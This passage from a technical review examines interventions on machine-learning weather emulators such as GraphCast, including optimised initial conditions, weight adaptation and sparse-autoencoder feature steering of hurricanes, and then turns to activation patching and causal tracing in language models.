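$$(2 \times 1 + 0 \times 2)^2 s^2 = 4s^2$$

in the emulator. An emulator with the wrong sensitivity can therefore produce exactly the right covariance. GraphCast could likewise handle the differences that arise in a real ensemble and still respond wrongly to a gust at a single point. For data assimilation, the realistic differences matter most. Someone who wants to know whether the network has learned how wind, temperature and moisture each affect the forecast has to disturb them separately.

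## Initial conditions optimised through an emulator

Once the real weather is known, a researcher can compute a gradient that shows which small changes to the starting state would most reduce the forecast's error. The researcher applies those changes, runs the forecast again, computes a new gradient and repeats. In most of the experiments described so far, a meteorologist chose the disturbance for a physical reason, but here an algorithm chooses it solely to make the emulator's forecast more accurate.

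Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this with GraphCast for two forecasts a day throughout 2020, a year outside its training data. They used a version with a 1-degree grid, whose two input states hold about 10.8 million numbers in all. Each search had five steps:

1. Run a two-day forecast from ERA5.
2. Compare it with ERA5 every six hours and combine the squared errors into one number, $\mathcal{L}$.
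3. Backpropagate $\mathcal{L}$ through the whole forecast to the two input states.
4. Move the input a little in the direction that reduces the error, $x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_i$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the move.
5. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the adjusted state.

GraphCast's weights stay fixed throughout. The optimisation lengthens the forecast gradually because the gradient of a long forecast is too erratic to follow from a starting point far from the optimum.

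With a 14-day search window, the mean squared error at day ten was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from unmodified ERA5. Each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim extended the window to 32 days and correlated the forecast's departures from normal 500 hPa heights with the real ones. This correlation stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33. Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because each search used weather data from the following weeks.

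A network can lower its squared error by blurring its forecasts, but the optimised forecasts kept about as much variability as ERA5 in most variables. The method also worked on 12 dates from MERRA-2, a reanalysis that GraphCast was not trained on. But MERRA-2 supplied both the starting states and the target, so this result doesn't show that the optimised states were closer to the real atmosphere.

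### Small changes, mostly specific to the day

The changes were about as large as the typical error in an estimate of the current atmosphere. At an average grid point, their standard deviation was 0.33 K for temperature at 850 hPa (roughly 1.5 km up) and 5 m for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface.

Averaged over the year, the changes to the starting states strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. This looks like a real correction, because weather balloon data also suggest that ERA5 underestimates the high-level flow towards the poles. But the average change was only about 0.04 K at 850 hPa, and adding the average changes alone to every starting state reduced the error by 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, and the average pattern is weak evidence about whether those were physically right.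 A map of how much the changes varied also shows a faint web that matches GraphCast's computational mesh, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere.

### Two ways to reduce the same error

The search may have corrected real errors in ERA5. It may also have found starting states whose errors cancel GraphCast's own faults. A small example shows how well the second can work. Suppose that a real quantity doubles at each step and gains a small amount $b$, while an emulator only doubles it:

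$$\text{real: } x_{n+1} = 2x_n + b, \qquad \text{emulator: } x_{n+1} = 2x_n.$$

When the emulator starts from the correct value $x_0$, its error grows to $(2^n - 1)\,b$ after $n$ steps. When it starts from the wrong value $x_0 + b$, it reaches $2x_0 + 2b$ after one step, while the real value is $2x_0 + b$. The error is still $b$ and stays the same at every later step.

| Model | Error after 10 steps from $x_0$ | Error after 10 steps from $x_0 + b$ |
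|---|---|---|
| The emulator | 1,023$b$ | $b$ |
| A second emulator with the same fault | 1,023$b$ | $b$ |
| A model without the fault | 0 | 1,024$b$ |

A search would settle close to $x_0 + b$ and cut the final error by 99.9%, while making the starting state less accurate. Running a second model from that state reveals the problem only if the second model doesn't have the same fault. In real forecasts, the starting state and the model are both imperfect, so an optimised change probably corrects errors in the state and also compensates for errors in the model.

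### Giving the optimised states to a second model

The method was first applied to the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim optimised GraphCast's initial conditions and reduced its ten-day error over the region by more than 90%. Pangu-Weather improved by a similar amount when started from the same conditions, so they concluded that model error accounted for little of the changes to the initial conditions.

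The larger sample did not support this. When Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 optimised states to Pangu-Weather, its error at day four fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The improvement peaked at day four, and some of the forecasts were worse than those from unmodified ERA5. They now think the changes are a mix of real corrections to the initial conditions and compensation for GraphCast's errors.

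These two percentages don't determine the proportions of the blend. Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two optimised states, has no input for vertical motion or rainfall, and needs the state interpolated to a finer grid. These limitations could hide genuine corrections. But both emulators learned from ERA5 and may share faults, which would make the changes look more genuine than they are.

Vonich and Hakim also considered whether the optimised states resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make an image classifier give the wrong label. Such changes sometimes work on a second network too. They argue that their states are different because the search reduces error instead of increasing it, because ten times as many iterations hardly reduced the error further, and because one starting state has to fit 56 consecutive maps. The first two arguments are weak, because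 the search in the example above also reduces error and stops improving at $b$, yet it leads to the wrong start. The third is better because the 56 maps contain 28 times as many numbers as the input, although consecutive maps are so alike that the ratio of independent numbers is much lower.

### Adjusting the network instead of the state

If a change to the starting state can compensate for a fault in the network, a change to the network should be able to compensate for an error in the starting state. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this in November. They kept the ERA5 starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights separately for each of 36 forecasts from 2017. For this they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that others developed for language models. It adds to a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$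 the product of two thin matrices,

$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbf{W} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A},$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ has $r$ columns, $\mathbf{A}$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Only $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ change during the search, so a small $r$ leaves few numbers to adjust.

With $r = 1$ in 64 matrices, or 90,112 adjustable numbers, the error at day ten fell by 86%, about as much as from optimising the starting state. Adjusting a single matrix, with 1,536 numbers, reduced the error by 71%, though it made the forecast slightly worse at six hours. A large drop in error at day ten is evidently easy to get when the search optimises against the known outcome.

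Vonich and Hakim then optimised the initial state and the model weights together, varying the balance between them. GraphCast's error in 500 hPa height over ten days fell by 74–80% whatever the balance, so the size of the improvement didn't show whether the original error lay in the state or the weights. This was a known problem in physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim cite Isaksen and colleagues (2005), who found that different measures of forecast error led to very different "corrections" of the initial state with similar benefits, and that these corrections often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

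To separate the two kinds of error, Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather as a gate during the search. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the ten-day forecasts of both models. If it helped GraphCast alone, they adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the optimised state alone then reduced the root-mean-square error of 500 hPa height, averaged over ten days. (The figures of 21% and 62% from the 2020 study refer to squared error and aren't directly comparable.)

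| Search | Improvement in GraphCast | Improvement in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 79% | 14% |
| With the gate | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10. With the adjusted weights added, GraphCast's improvement returned to 75%. Vonich and Hakim infer that the gate moved compensation for GraphCast's errors from the starting state to the weights.

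That is plausible, but the smaller gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap narrowed mostly because GraphCast's improvement fell by 48 points, while Pangu-Weather's rose by only 7. Pangu-Weather was also no longer an independent test, because the gate had selected changes that improved its forecasts. On half of the dates, the gated search did worse than an ungated search that was stopped at the best point for Pangu-Weather. The adjusted weights also did not improve GraphCast in general. Without the matching starting state, they improved the forecast by 7% on day one but worsened it by 9% on day five.

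Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that flaws shared by both emulators, and biases in ERA5, can pass the gate. Testing the gated states in a third model that was not used in the search would be a cleaner check.

### What the 30-day forecasts imply about predictability

In the 2020 study, Vonich and Hakim found hundreds of starting states that gave skilful forecasts of real weather beyond two weeks. They argued that no such states should exist if fast-growing small-scale errors limit forecasts to about two weeks. The result suggested to them that small-scale errors in the atmosphere affect the large scales only weakly.

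Selz and Craig trust physics-based models more on this question and cite this as the alternative to their own view. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz report that forecasts from one such model stay useful for 8.5 days with today's initial errors and for at most 13 days however small those errors become. GraphCast lacks the fast growth of small-scale errors that causes this limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that large-scale errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate in a network trained only on the slow variables of the two-scale Lorenz 96 equations.

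Vonich and Hakim reply that they verified their forecasts against the real weather, not another run of GraphCast, so the missing growth may be a sign that small scales matter little rather than a defect. This answers part of the objection, since comparing two GraphCast runs could only have shown how GraphCast behaves. It doesn't address the search's use of data from after the start of the forecast.

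The doubling example shows why that matters. Replace the constant $b$ with an unpredictable kick $b_n$ at each step, representing the influence of small-scale weather. If the emulator starts from

$$x_0 + \frac{b_0}{2} + \frac{b_1}{4} + \frac{b_2}{8} + \dots,$$

its error never exceeds the largest kick. This start always exists, but nobody can calculate it without knowing all the later kicks. A starting state that is good for 30 days can therefore exist even if no forecaster could ever see beyond two weeks.

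Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, proposed an explanation along these lines. For certain chaotic systems, a theorem called the shadowing lemma guarantees that a path with a small error at every step stays close to an exact path of the system that starts from a slightly different point. GraphCast's optimised forecasts might "shadow" ERA5 in this way. The growth rates fit this explanation, since errors in the optimised forecasts doubled every 5.8 days, whereas the difference between two ordinary GraphCast runs doubles in about a day. In the 14-day searches, the errors also began to grow faster after day 14, the end of the period over which the search had reduced them.

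Optimising initial conditions in single precision improved forecasts little beyond 14 days, because longer forecasts needed increasingly fine adjustments to those conditions. Single precision stores a temperature near 280 K to within about 0.00003 K. If forecast skill in the second fortnight depends on details that small, no observing system could measure them.

In November, Vonich and Hakim reported that fitting a separate weight adjustment to each day of the forecast reduced the error over ten days by 87%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. Such a flexible fit can reproduce one particular stretch of weather without representing the atmosphere correctly. They write that this makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts less certain, and that they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

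### Tests outside the optimised system

An optimiser uses anything that improves the score, including the faults of the model it runs on. An optimised intervention that works in that model is therefore poor evidence about the world until it also works in a system that was not used in the search, preferably one with different faults. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) reports that disturbances optimised directly by gradient to change a rainfall forecast were meteorologically unrealistic.

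A physics-based model is a better second system than another emulator trained on ERA5. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used one to test disturbances optimised for the opposite purpose. They used the emulator FuXi to find the small changes in wind and temperature that would most alter its five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones, then applied the same changes in the physics-based regional model WRF. In both models, these disturbances grew faster than random ones and faster than typical differences between earlier and later forecasts. Shared training can't explain the agreement, because WRF was not trained on ERA5. Vonich and Hakim have not yet tried their optimised states in a physics-based model.

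Giving the optimiser fewer numbers to adjust also leaves it less room to exploit faults in the model. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the sea by 4 K in JAX-GCM, a physics-based atmosphere model, and searched for the ocean cooling that would best restore temperatures on land. They adjusted only five numbers for each eight-day period, one per band of latitude. The cooling removed 92% of the warming over land, and it also worked in the emulator LUCIE and the hybrid NeuralGCM without further optimisation.

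This test was easier to pass because a crude intervention also does well. In JAX-GCM, the optimised pattern reduced the mean squared temperature error by a factor of 27, and equal cooling in all five bands with the same overall strength reduced it by a factor of 21. NeuralGCM also shares its solver for large-scale flow with JAX-GCM.

The most direct test of the GraphCast states is to compare them with measurements. Brunstein, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of optimal atmospheric predictability using machine learning-based forecasting models*, set out to compare optimised states over Europe with local reanalyses and conventional observations. Observations that ERA5 did not use would be the most informative. An optimised state should be closer to them than ERA5 is if it corrects errors in ERA5, but no closer, or even further away, if it mainly cancels GraphCast's faults.

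## Interventions on the internal features of weather emulators

Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's weights, changing thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning to a meteorologist. Editing features found by a sparse autoencoder is more selective. One such feature might be a direction in the activations that becomes active in hurricanes. Researchers developed this method on language models, and since December 2025 several groups have tried it on weather emulators, where they can compare the edited forecast with the weather that followed.

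### Training a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 state between 1979 and 2019 and recorded the activations after layer 8, halfway through the network. This gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers, one for each mesh point and time. They then trained an autoencoder to rebuild each list $\mathbf{v}$ from a few entries in a dictionary of 4,096 features:

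$$\boldsymbol{\alpha} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}} = W_{dec}\,\boldsymbol{\alpha} + \mathbf{b}.$$

$W_{enc}$ turns the 512 numbers into 4,096 scores. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ holds each feature's activation, which is its strength at that point. Training minimises the distance between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, with an extra term that brings long-unused features back into use.

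The training uses no weather labels, so researchers must then work out what each feature responds to. MacMillan and Ouellette found features for the tropical rain belt, for rainforests in daylight and for the heating of deserts. Two other features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from other variables, but note that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast also receives the time of year, so a feature that marked high latitudes in late winter would look much the same. Years with unusually little ice could help separate the two explanations.

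They also ran the control that the disturbance experiments lacked, by training an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. The autoencoder's features also had daily and seasonal cycles because the input weather has them, so those cycles aren't evidence of learning. But most of the active features in the untrained network just marked particular regions of the globe, while those in the trained network corresponded much better to weather.

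To find a cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette tested how well each feature alone could predict which mesh points lay inside a tropical cyclone, using maps that volunteers had labelled. The best one, feature 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclone points detected, and 1 is perfect.) The best of the 512 individual numbers scored 0.01. The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, where a single number already scored 0.30. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, the stationary highs that divert storms, so an autoencoder evidently doesn't find a feature for every named weather phenomenon.

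### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, and putting it back into GraphCast would disturb the forecast even without an edit. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore kept the reconstruction error and changed only the chosen feature. Multiplying its activation $\alpha_f$ by $1 + \gamma$ amounts to

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{edited}} = \mathbf{v} + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,\mathbf{w}_f,$$

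where $\mathbf{w}_f$ is the feature's direction. Nothing changes directly at points where the feature is inactive.

The ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida started on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly, and the edit was repeated at layer 8 in each of the 40 steps. The seven values of $\gamma$ ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and negative values weakened the storm. At 0.5 the storm grew unphysically, without limit, but in the other runs it kept roughly its usual track and weakened over land. The unlimited growth may come from the design of the edit, since a stronger storm activates the feature more, and the same percentage increase then adds more to the activation at the next step.

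To check the balance between the pressure force and the centrifugal and Coriolis forces around the eye, MacMillan and Ouellette used the formula

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f_c\,v,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the wind speed around it and $f_c$ the Coriolis parameter. They calculated the wind that each edited storm's pressure field required, and for moderate edits it agreed with the forecast wind. The feature therefore does more than raise the wind speed in the output.

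However, the later layers may produce the balance. Eight layers follow the edit, and they could restore balance to almost any storm they receive. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, which they call self-repair. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* makes it more likely. In unedited forecasts from three emulators, including GraphCast, motions smaller than about 1,000 km moved closer to balance through successive layers, and the measured imbalance fell by about 30%. A balanced hurricane is therefore weak evidence that the feature itself represents how wind and pressure depend on each other.

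### Convection and rotation in seven storms

GraphCast systematically underestimates the strength of rapidly intensifying cyclones. Gu and Last used the same autoencoder to test whether features linked to the ingredients of a cyclone could change this bias. They labelled features by the ERA5 variable that was most unusual where the feature was active. They associated feature 2401 with convection because it was active where air was rising strongly, and feature 3316 with low-level vorticity, the local rotation of the air. To exclude chance matches, they compared each association with 127 versions of the data in which they had rotated the feature's map to other longitudes. The procedure still labelled 2.7% of features in data with no real association.

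They chose seven storms (Ida, Michael, Haishen, Goni, Haiyan, Patricia and Wilma) and ran GraphCast for 96 hours from before each one intensified. At every six-hour step, they changed a feature's activation $a$ within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position:

$$a' = a + (s - 1)\,\max(a - a_{\text{calm}},\, 0).$$

Here $a_{\text{calm}}$ is the feature's typical activation at that place and time of year without a storm, and $s$ is the strength of the edit. If the calm level is 1 and a storm raises the activation to 5, then $s = 0$ returns it to 1, $s = 1$ leaves it at 5, and $s = 3$ raises it to 13.

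Returning the convection feature to its calm level reduced the fall in the storms' central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa. For the vorticity feature, the median reduction was 3.0 hPa. As a control, Gu and Last applied the same rule to features that were active about as often worldwide but were not associated with storms. These changes reduced the fall by less than 0.1 hPa.

This contrast is limited evidence because, inside the storms, the control features were active at only about 2% of the level of the convection features. The rule removes only activity above the calm level, so there was almost nothing to remove in the controls. Gu and Last also tried random directions, scaled to the same size as the real edit. This controls better for size, but they ran it only for a group of three convection features, while the 2.5 and 3.0 hPa results come from single features. Editing other features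 that are strongly active in the storm, such as ones associated with humidity, would be more informative. If those edits removed just as much deepening, the effect would depend on disturbing the storm's representation rather than on convection or vorticity in particular.

Gu and Last then amplified the two features to see whether the forecasts improved. They measured the error in the storm's lowest pressure against ERA5 over the period of intensification. With the best of six strengths for each storm, amplifying convection reduced the error by a median of 51%. But a forecaster would not know the best strength in advance. When Gu and Last chose it from the other six storms, the benefit disappeared:

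| Storm | Unmodified error (hPa) | Convection, best strength in hindsight | Convection, strength from the other storms | Vorticity, strength from the other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Michael | 6.4 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Haishen | 4.9 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Goni | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Haiyan | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
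| Patricia | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Wilma | 11.4 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Median | 6.4 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Intervening on the vorticity feature worked much better. The selected strength was 3 for every storm, and it reduced the error in all seven. This was also the largest strength that Gu and Last tried, so the best value may be higher. In a further test on five Southern Hemisphere storms, doubling the group of convection features reduced the error by 5% to 70% in four storms and raised it by 9% in the fifth.

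The last column shows a standard statistical correction, which takes the average error at each lead time in the other six storms and adds it to the forecast pressure. Its median error was about the same as that of the vorticity feature. The gap of 0.3 hPa is weak evidence of a real difference, because the errors of the unmodified forecasts differed by up to that much between two sets of runs. The statistical correction contains no information about convection or rotation. It works because GraphCast makes these storms too weak, so any edit that strengthens them by a suitable amount will reduce the error. The improvement therefore shows that editing the vorticity feature is an effective way to change storm strength, but it doesn't show that the feature represents vorticity.

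Gu and Last argue that editing a feature has an advantage over the statistical correction because the whole forecast storm evolves with the change. Some of their evidence supports this. Two days into the forecast of Ida, doubling the vorticity features at every step had raised the activation of MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature by 65%, while giving GraphCast the ERA5 state at each step had raised it by 85%. But Gu and Last scored only the storm's lowest pressure, so it is unclear whether the rest of the edited storm was more accurate.

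Their reference, ERA5, is also imperfect. It is GraphCast's training target, and in these seven storms its lowest pressure is more than 40 hPa above the best measurements. An edit that moved a forecast most of the way to the real pressure would have scored very badly against it.

### An important feature without a physical meaning

Gu and Last used a separate test to find the feature whose removal raised the two-day height error by 19%. They rotated the input weather around the globe by five different angles. Most features should move with the weather, but six stayed on the same mesh points every time. Removing one of these six raised the error by an average of 1.5 m, from roughly 8 m, across six starting dates in 2020. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but followed the land made almost no difference. Several other mesh-bound features, especially those covering smaller areas,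 had smaller effects.

GraphCast's mesh may explain why a feature without a physical meaning matters to the forecast. Some mesh points have long-range connections and others have only short ones, and MacMillan and Ouellette note that one might expect the network to represent the two kinds differently. Gu and Last suggest that features tied to the mesh help carry local signals across the globe. In their preliminary check, removing one such feature hardly changed the effect of amplifying the vorticity feature.

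The 19% may overstate how much information this feature carries. The feature is active at the same points in all weather, so if its strength also varies little, it gives the later layers a nearly constant input. Setting it to zero would then give those layers an input unlike any in training, which could by itself make the forecast worse. Replacing the feature's activation with its average would test this. If the error stayed low, that would suggest GraphCast's forecast depends on the constant but not on the feature's variations.

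### Heatwaves and air pollution

Two studies have steered features in other emulators. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) trained a modified sparse autoencoder on SONNY, a small weather transformer, and found a feature that was most active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. Adding the feature's direction to the activations warmed the 24-hour forecast for Europe by up to 1.4 K on average, and by more than 3 K in parts of France and Spain. The height of the 500 hPa surface changed along with the temperature, and surface pressure fell, as expected over hot land.

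The warming was almost exactly proportional to the size of the push, which Cheon interprets as a sign that the feature encodes heatwave intensity on a continuous scale. But nearly any small push produces a proportional response, and this one came at the last transformer block, where little computation remained that could make the response nonlinear. The experiment also has no control direction. Cheon writes in the abstract that steering confirmed a typhoon feature, but the steering experiment covers only the heatwave feature. The "circuit" that Cheon traces back to earlier layers rests on correlations between features rather than on interventions.

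Chemistry offers a firmer reference. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, studied a version of Microsoft's Aurora that forecasts air pollution, and intervened on both its input and its features. On the input side, they added nitrogen oxides everywhere and followed the ozone for five days. Nitric oxide destroys ozone directly,

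$$\mathrm{NO} + \mathrm{O_3} \rightarrow \mathrm{NO_2} + \mathrm{O_2},$$

but nitrogen oxides also help produce ozone in sunlight, so the correct response depends on the surroundings. Aurora reproduced some of this chemistry, including the suppression of ozone. It also forecast combinations of gases that are chemically inconsistent, and wildfire plumes faded towards normal background levels. The fading isn't entirely a fault of what Aurora learned, because it receives no information during the forecast about whether a fire is still burning.

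Hu and colleagues found features inside the network that changed the chemical forecast when steered, but these features did not correspond neatly to individual processes. Overall, the activations still mostly reflected the weather Aurora had learned before it was trained on pollution. Steering identified parts of the network that control the forecast, while the input tests exposed errors in Aurora's chemistry.

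### Results from observation alone

Other recent work on emulators examines activations without intervening on them. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* compared GraphCast's features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The researchers trained five autoencoders at each of the 16 layers, differing only in their random starting values. Each attribute was spread over several features, and the best features for position often matched the pressure pattern too. All five autoencoders showed this arrangement, but their individual features differed. At layer 8, the F1 score of the best position feature ranged from 0.35 to 0.51.

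This matters for the hurricane experiments because MacMillan and Ouellette found their cyclone feature with a single autoencoder, which Gu and Last reused. Another autoencoder might have divided the same activations differently, and its "convection feature" might have affected the storms differently. Repeating the edits with a second autoencoder would show how much the results depend on the choice of autoencoder.

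The layer at which a feature is edited also matters. From layer 8 onward, but not in earlier layers, the best features matched a cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position. MacMillan and Ouellette, and later Gu and Last, therefore intervened at about the point where GraphCast's description of the present storm turns into a forecast, and strengthening a feature there is not equivalent to putting a stronger storm into the input.

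The same paper cites an October 2026 study in which Mathai and colleagues found GraphCast features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist from layer to layer. This finding is also a correspondence, so it doesn't show that GraphCast uses those features.

*Intermediate decoding* works without an autoencoder. The researchers took the activations after each layer of GraphCast, Aurora and a coarser-resolution emulator called ArchesWeather, and used a trained linear map to convert them into inputs for the network's output stage, which showed the forecast as it stood at that layer. Skipping the later layers is technically an intervention, but its purpose here was to read the activations. Even with all 16 of GraphCast's layers skipped, the predicted change in 500 hPa height had a correlation of 0.82 with the full forecast's. The layers then mostly adjusted large weather patterns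 first and small ones later.

*The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this order arises because emulators solve physical equations of their own, in which the activations at each mesh point move like a particle towards the minimum of a learned energy. Large early changes and small later ones fit this explanation, but they also fit any network that reduces its error step by step, because most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, as the decoding study notes. Skipping one layer at a time and running the rest normally would directly test whether early layers are needed for large patterns and late layers for small ones.

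Craig and colleagues also argue that different emulators represent the atmosphere in similar ways. In preliminary results, they measured how closely the similarities between atmospheric states in GraphCast match those in Aurora. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the score was about 0.5 in the winter middle latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics. However, the two models share much of their training data and could have learned the same shortcuts from it.

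### Testing a feature's label

Gu and Last could compare an edited forecast with ERA5, but this would test only the forecast, not whether a feature represents the process it is labeled as. In a cyclone, rising air, rotation, moisture and low pressure occur together, so a feature associated with one will usually be associated with the others. Strengthening a feature associated with any of them could lower the forecast pressure.

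A physics-based model could provide a more specific reference. Suppose a researcher adds heat to the rising air of a storm in such a model, as stronger convection would. Rainfall increases, and the pressure, winds and upper-level temperature respond. The researcher could then amplify GraphCast's convection feature until its forecast rainfall increases by the same amount, and compare the other variables. Matching the rainfall avoids an arbitrary choice of how much to amplify the feature. If the pressure fell by a similar amount and the warming appeared at the same height, the feature would at least have the effects of stronger convection. The edit might still pass this test by merely selecting a more intense storm from the patterns in ERA5, because intense storms there also have heavier rain and warmer cores. That explanation would be less plausible if the responses also matched when the researcher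 added the heat and activated the feature in a place where ERA5 has no storms.

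## Activation patching and steering in language models

Researchers could run a physics-based model to test whether a feature in a weather model is correctly labeled "convection", but language models have no equivalent. Researchers instead write prompts with an obvious right answer, then intervene on the activations to find out which components produce it. They usually know what the model should output, but not how it should get there.

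### Five interventions on one sentence

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token.

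Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the logit difference,

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

The model assigns "Mary" $e^{\Delta}$ times the probability of "John", where $\Delta$ is the difference between their logits. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, $\Delta$ averaged 3.56 over such prompts, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35.

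Ablation removes what a component contributes. The simplest method sets a head's output to zero, but the zero may itself do damage, as with GraphCast's mesh-bound feature. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name belongs in this position, but not which name belongs there or that one name occurs twice.

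Activation patching uses a second prompt. Suppose the base run processes the sentence above and the donor run processes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". The experimenter copies one activation from the donor run into the base run. If $\Delta$ falls, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) note in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the choice of the second prompt essentially defines the task. Here the prompts differ only in the repeated name, so a head whose output indicates "a person's name comes next" would have nearly the same output in both. Patching it would change almost nothing, even if the model relies on that head.

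A patched attention head can affect the model's output directly, or indirectly by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these routes by replacing the head's output only in the input to one chosen later component, while every other component receives the original.

Steering adds a direction to an activation $x$. To push the model towards "John", one could average the activation over many prompts that end in "John", subtract the average over prompts that end in "Mary", and add a multiple $m$ of the difference:

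$$x' = x + m\,(\bar{x}_{\text{John}} - \bar{x}_{\text{Mary}}).$$

Scaling a sparse feature works the same way in a language model as in GraphCast. Multiplying an inactive feature's activation leaves it at zero, so researchers turn the feature on by adding a fixed multiple of its direction to the model's activations.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Each of these operations can break a behaviour that works. Researchers can also spoil the prompt first, so that the model fails, and then restore one activation from a normal run. Breaking tests whether a component is necessary, and restoring tests whether it is sufficient. Both answers hold only for the rest of the network as it is. Suppose that a behaviour depends on two heads, A and B:

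| How the heads combine | Break A alone | Spoil both, then restore A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns |
| Both heads are needed | Behaviour fails | Behaviour stays broken |

Breaking A would not reveal its role in the first case, and restoring A would not reveal it in the second. Calling a restored activation "sufficient" also overstates its role, because it has an effect only if the later layers process it normally.

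### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

In 2022, restoration became a standard way to look for stored facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method they called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It takes three runs:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation. The model should answer "Seattle".
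2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one token and one layer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects just before the answer, but not this early in the sentence. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

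To test whether the MLPs computed the information or only passed it on, they restored a state as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values in the noisy run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not have a similar effect. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs turn "Space Needle" into information about the Space Needle, at least for prompts of this kind.

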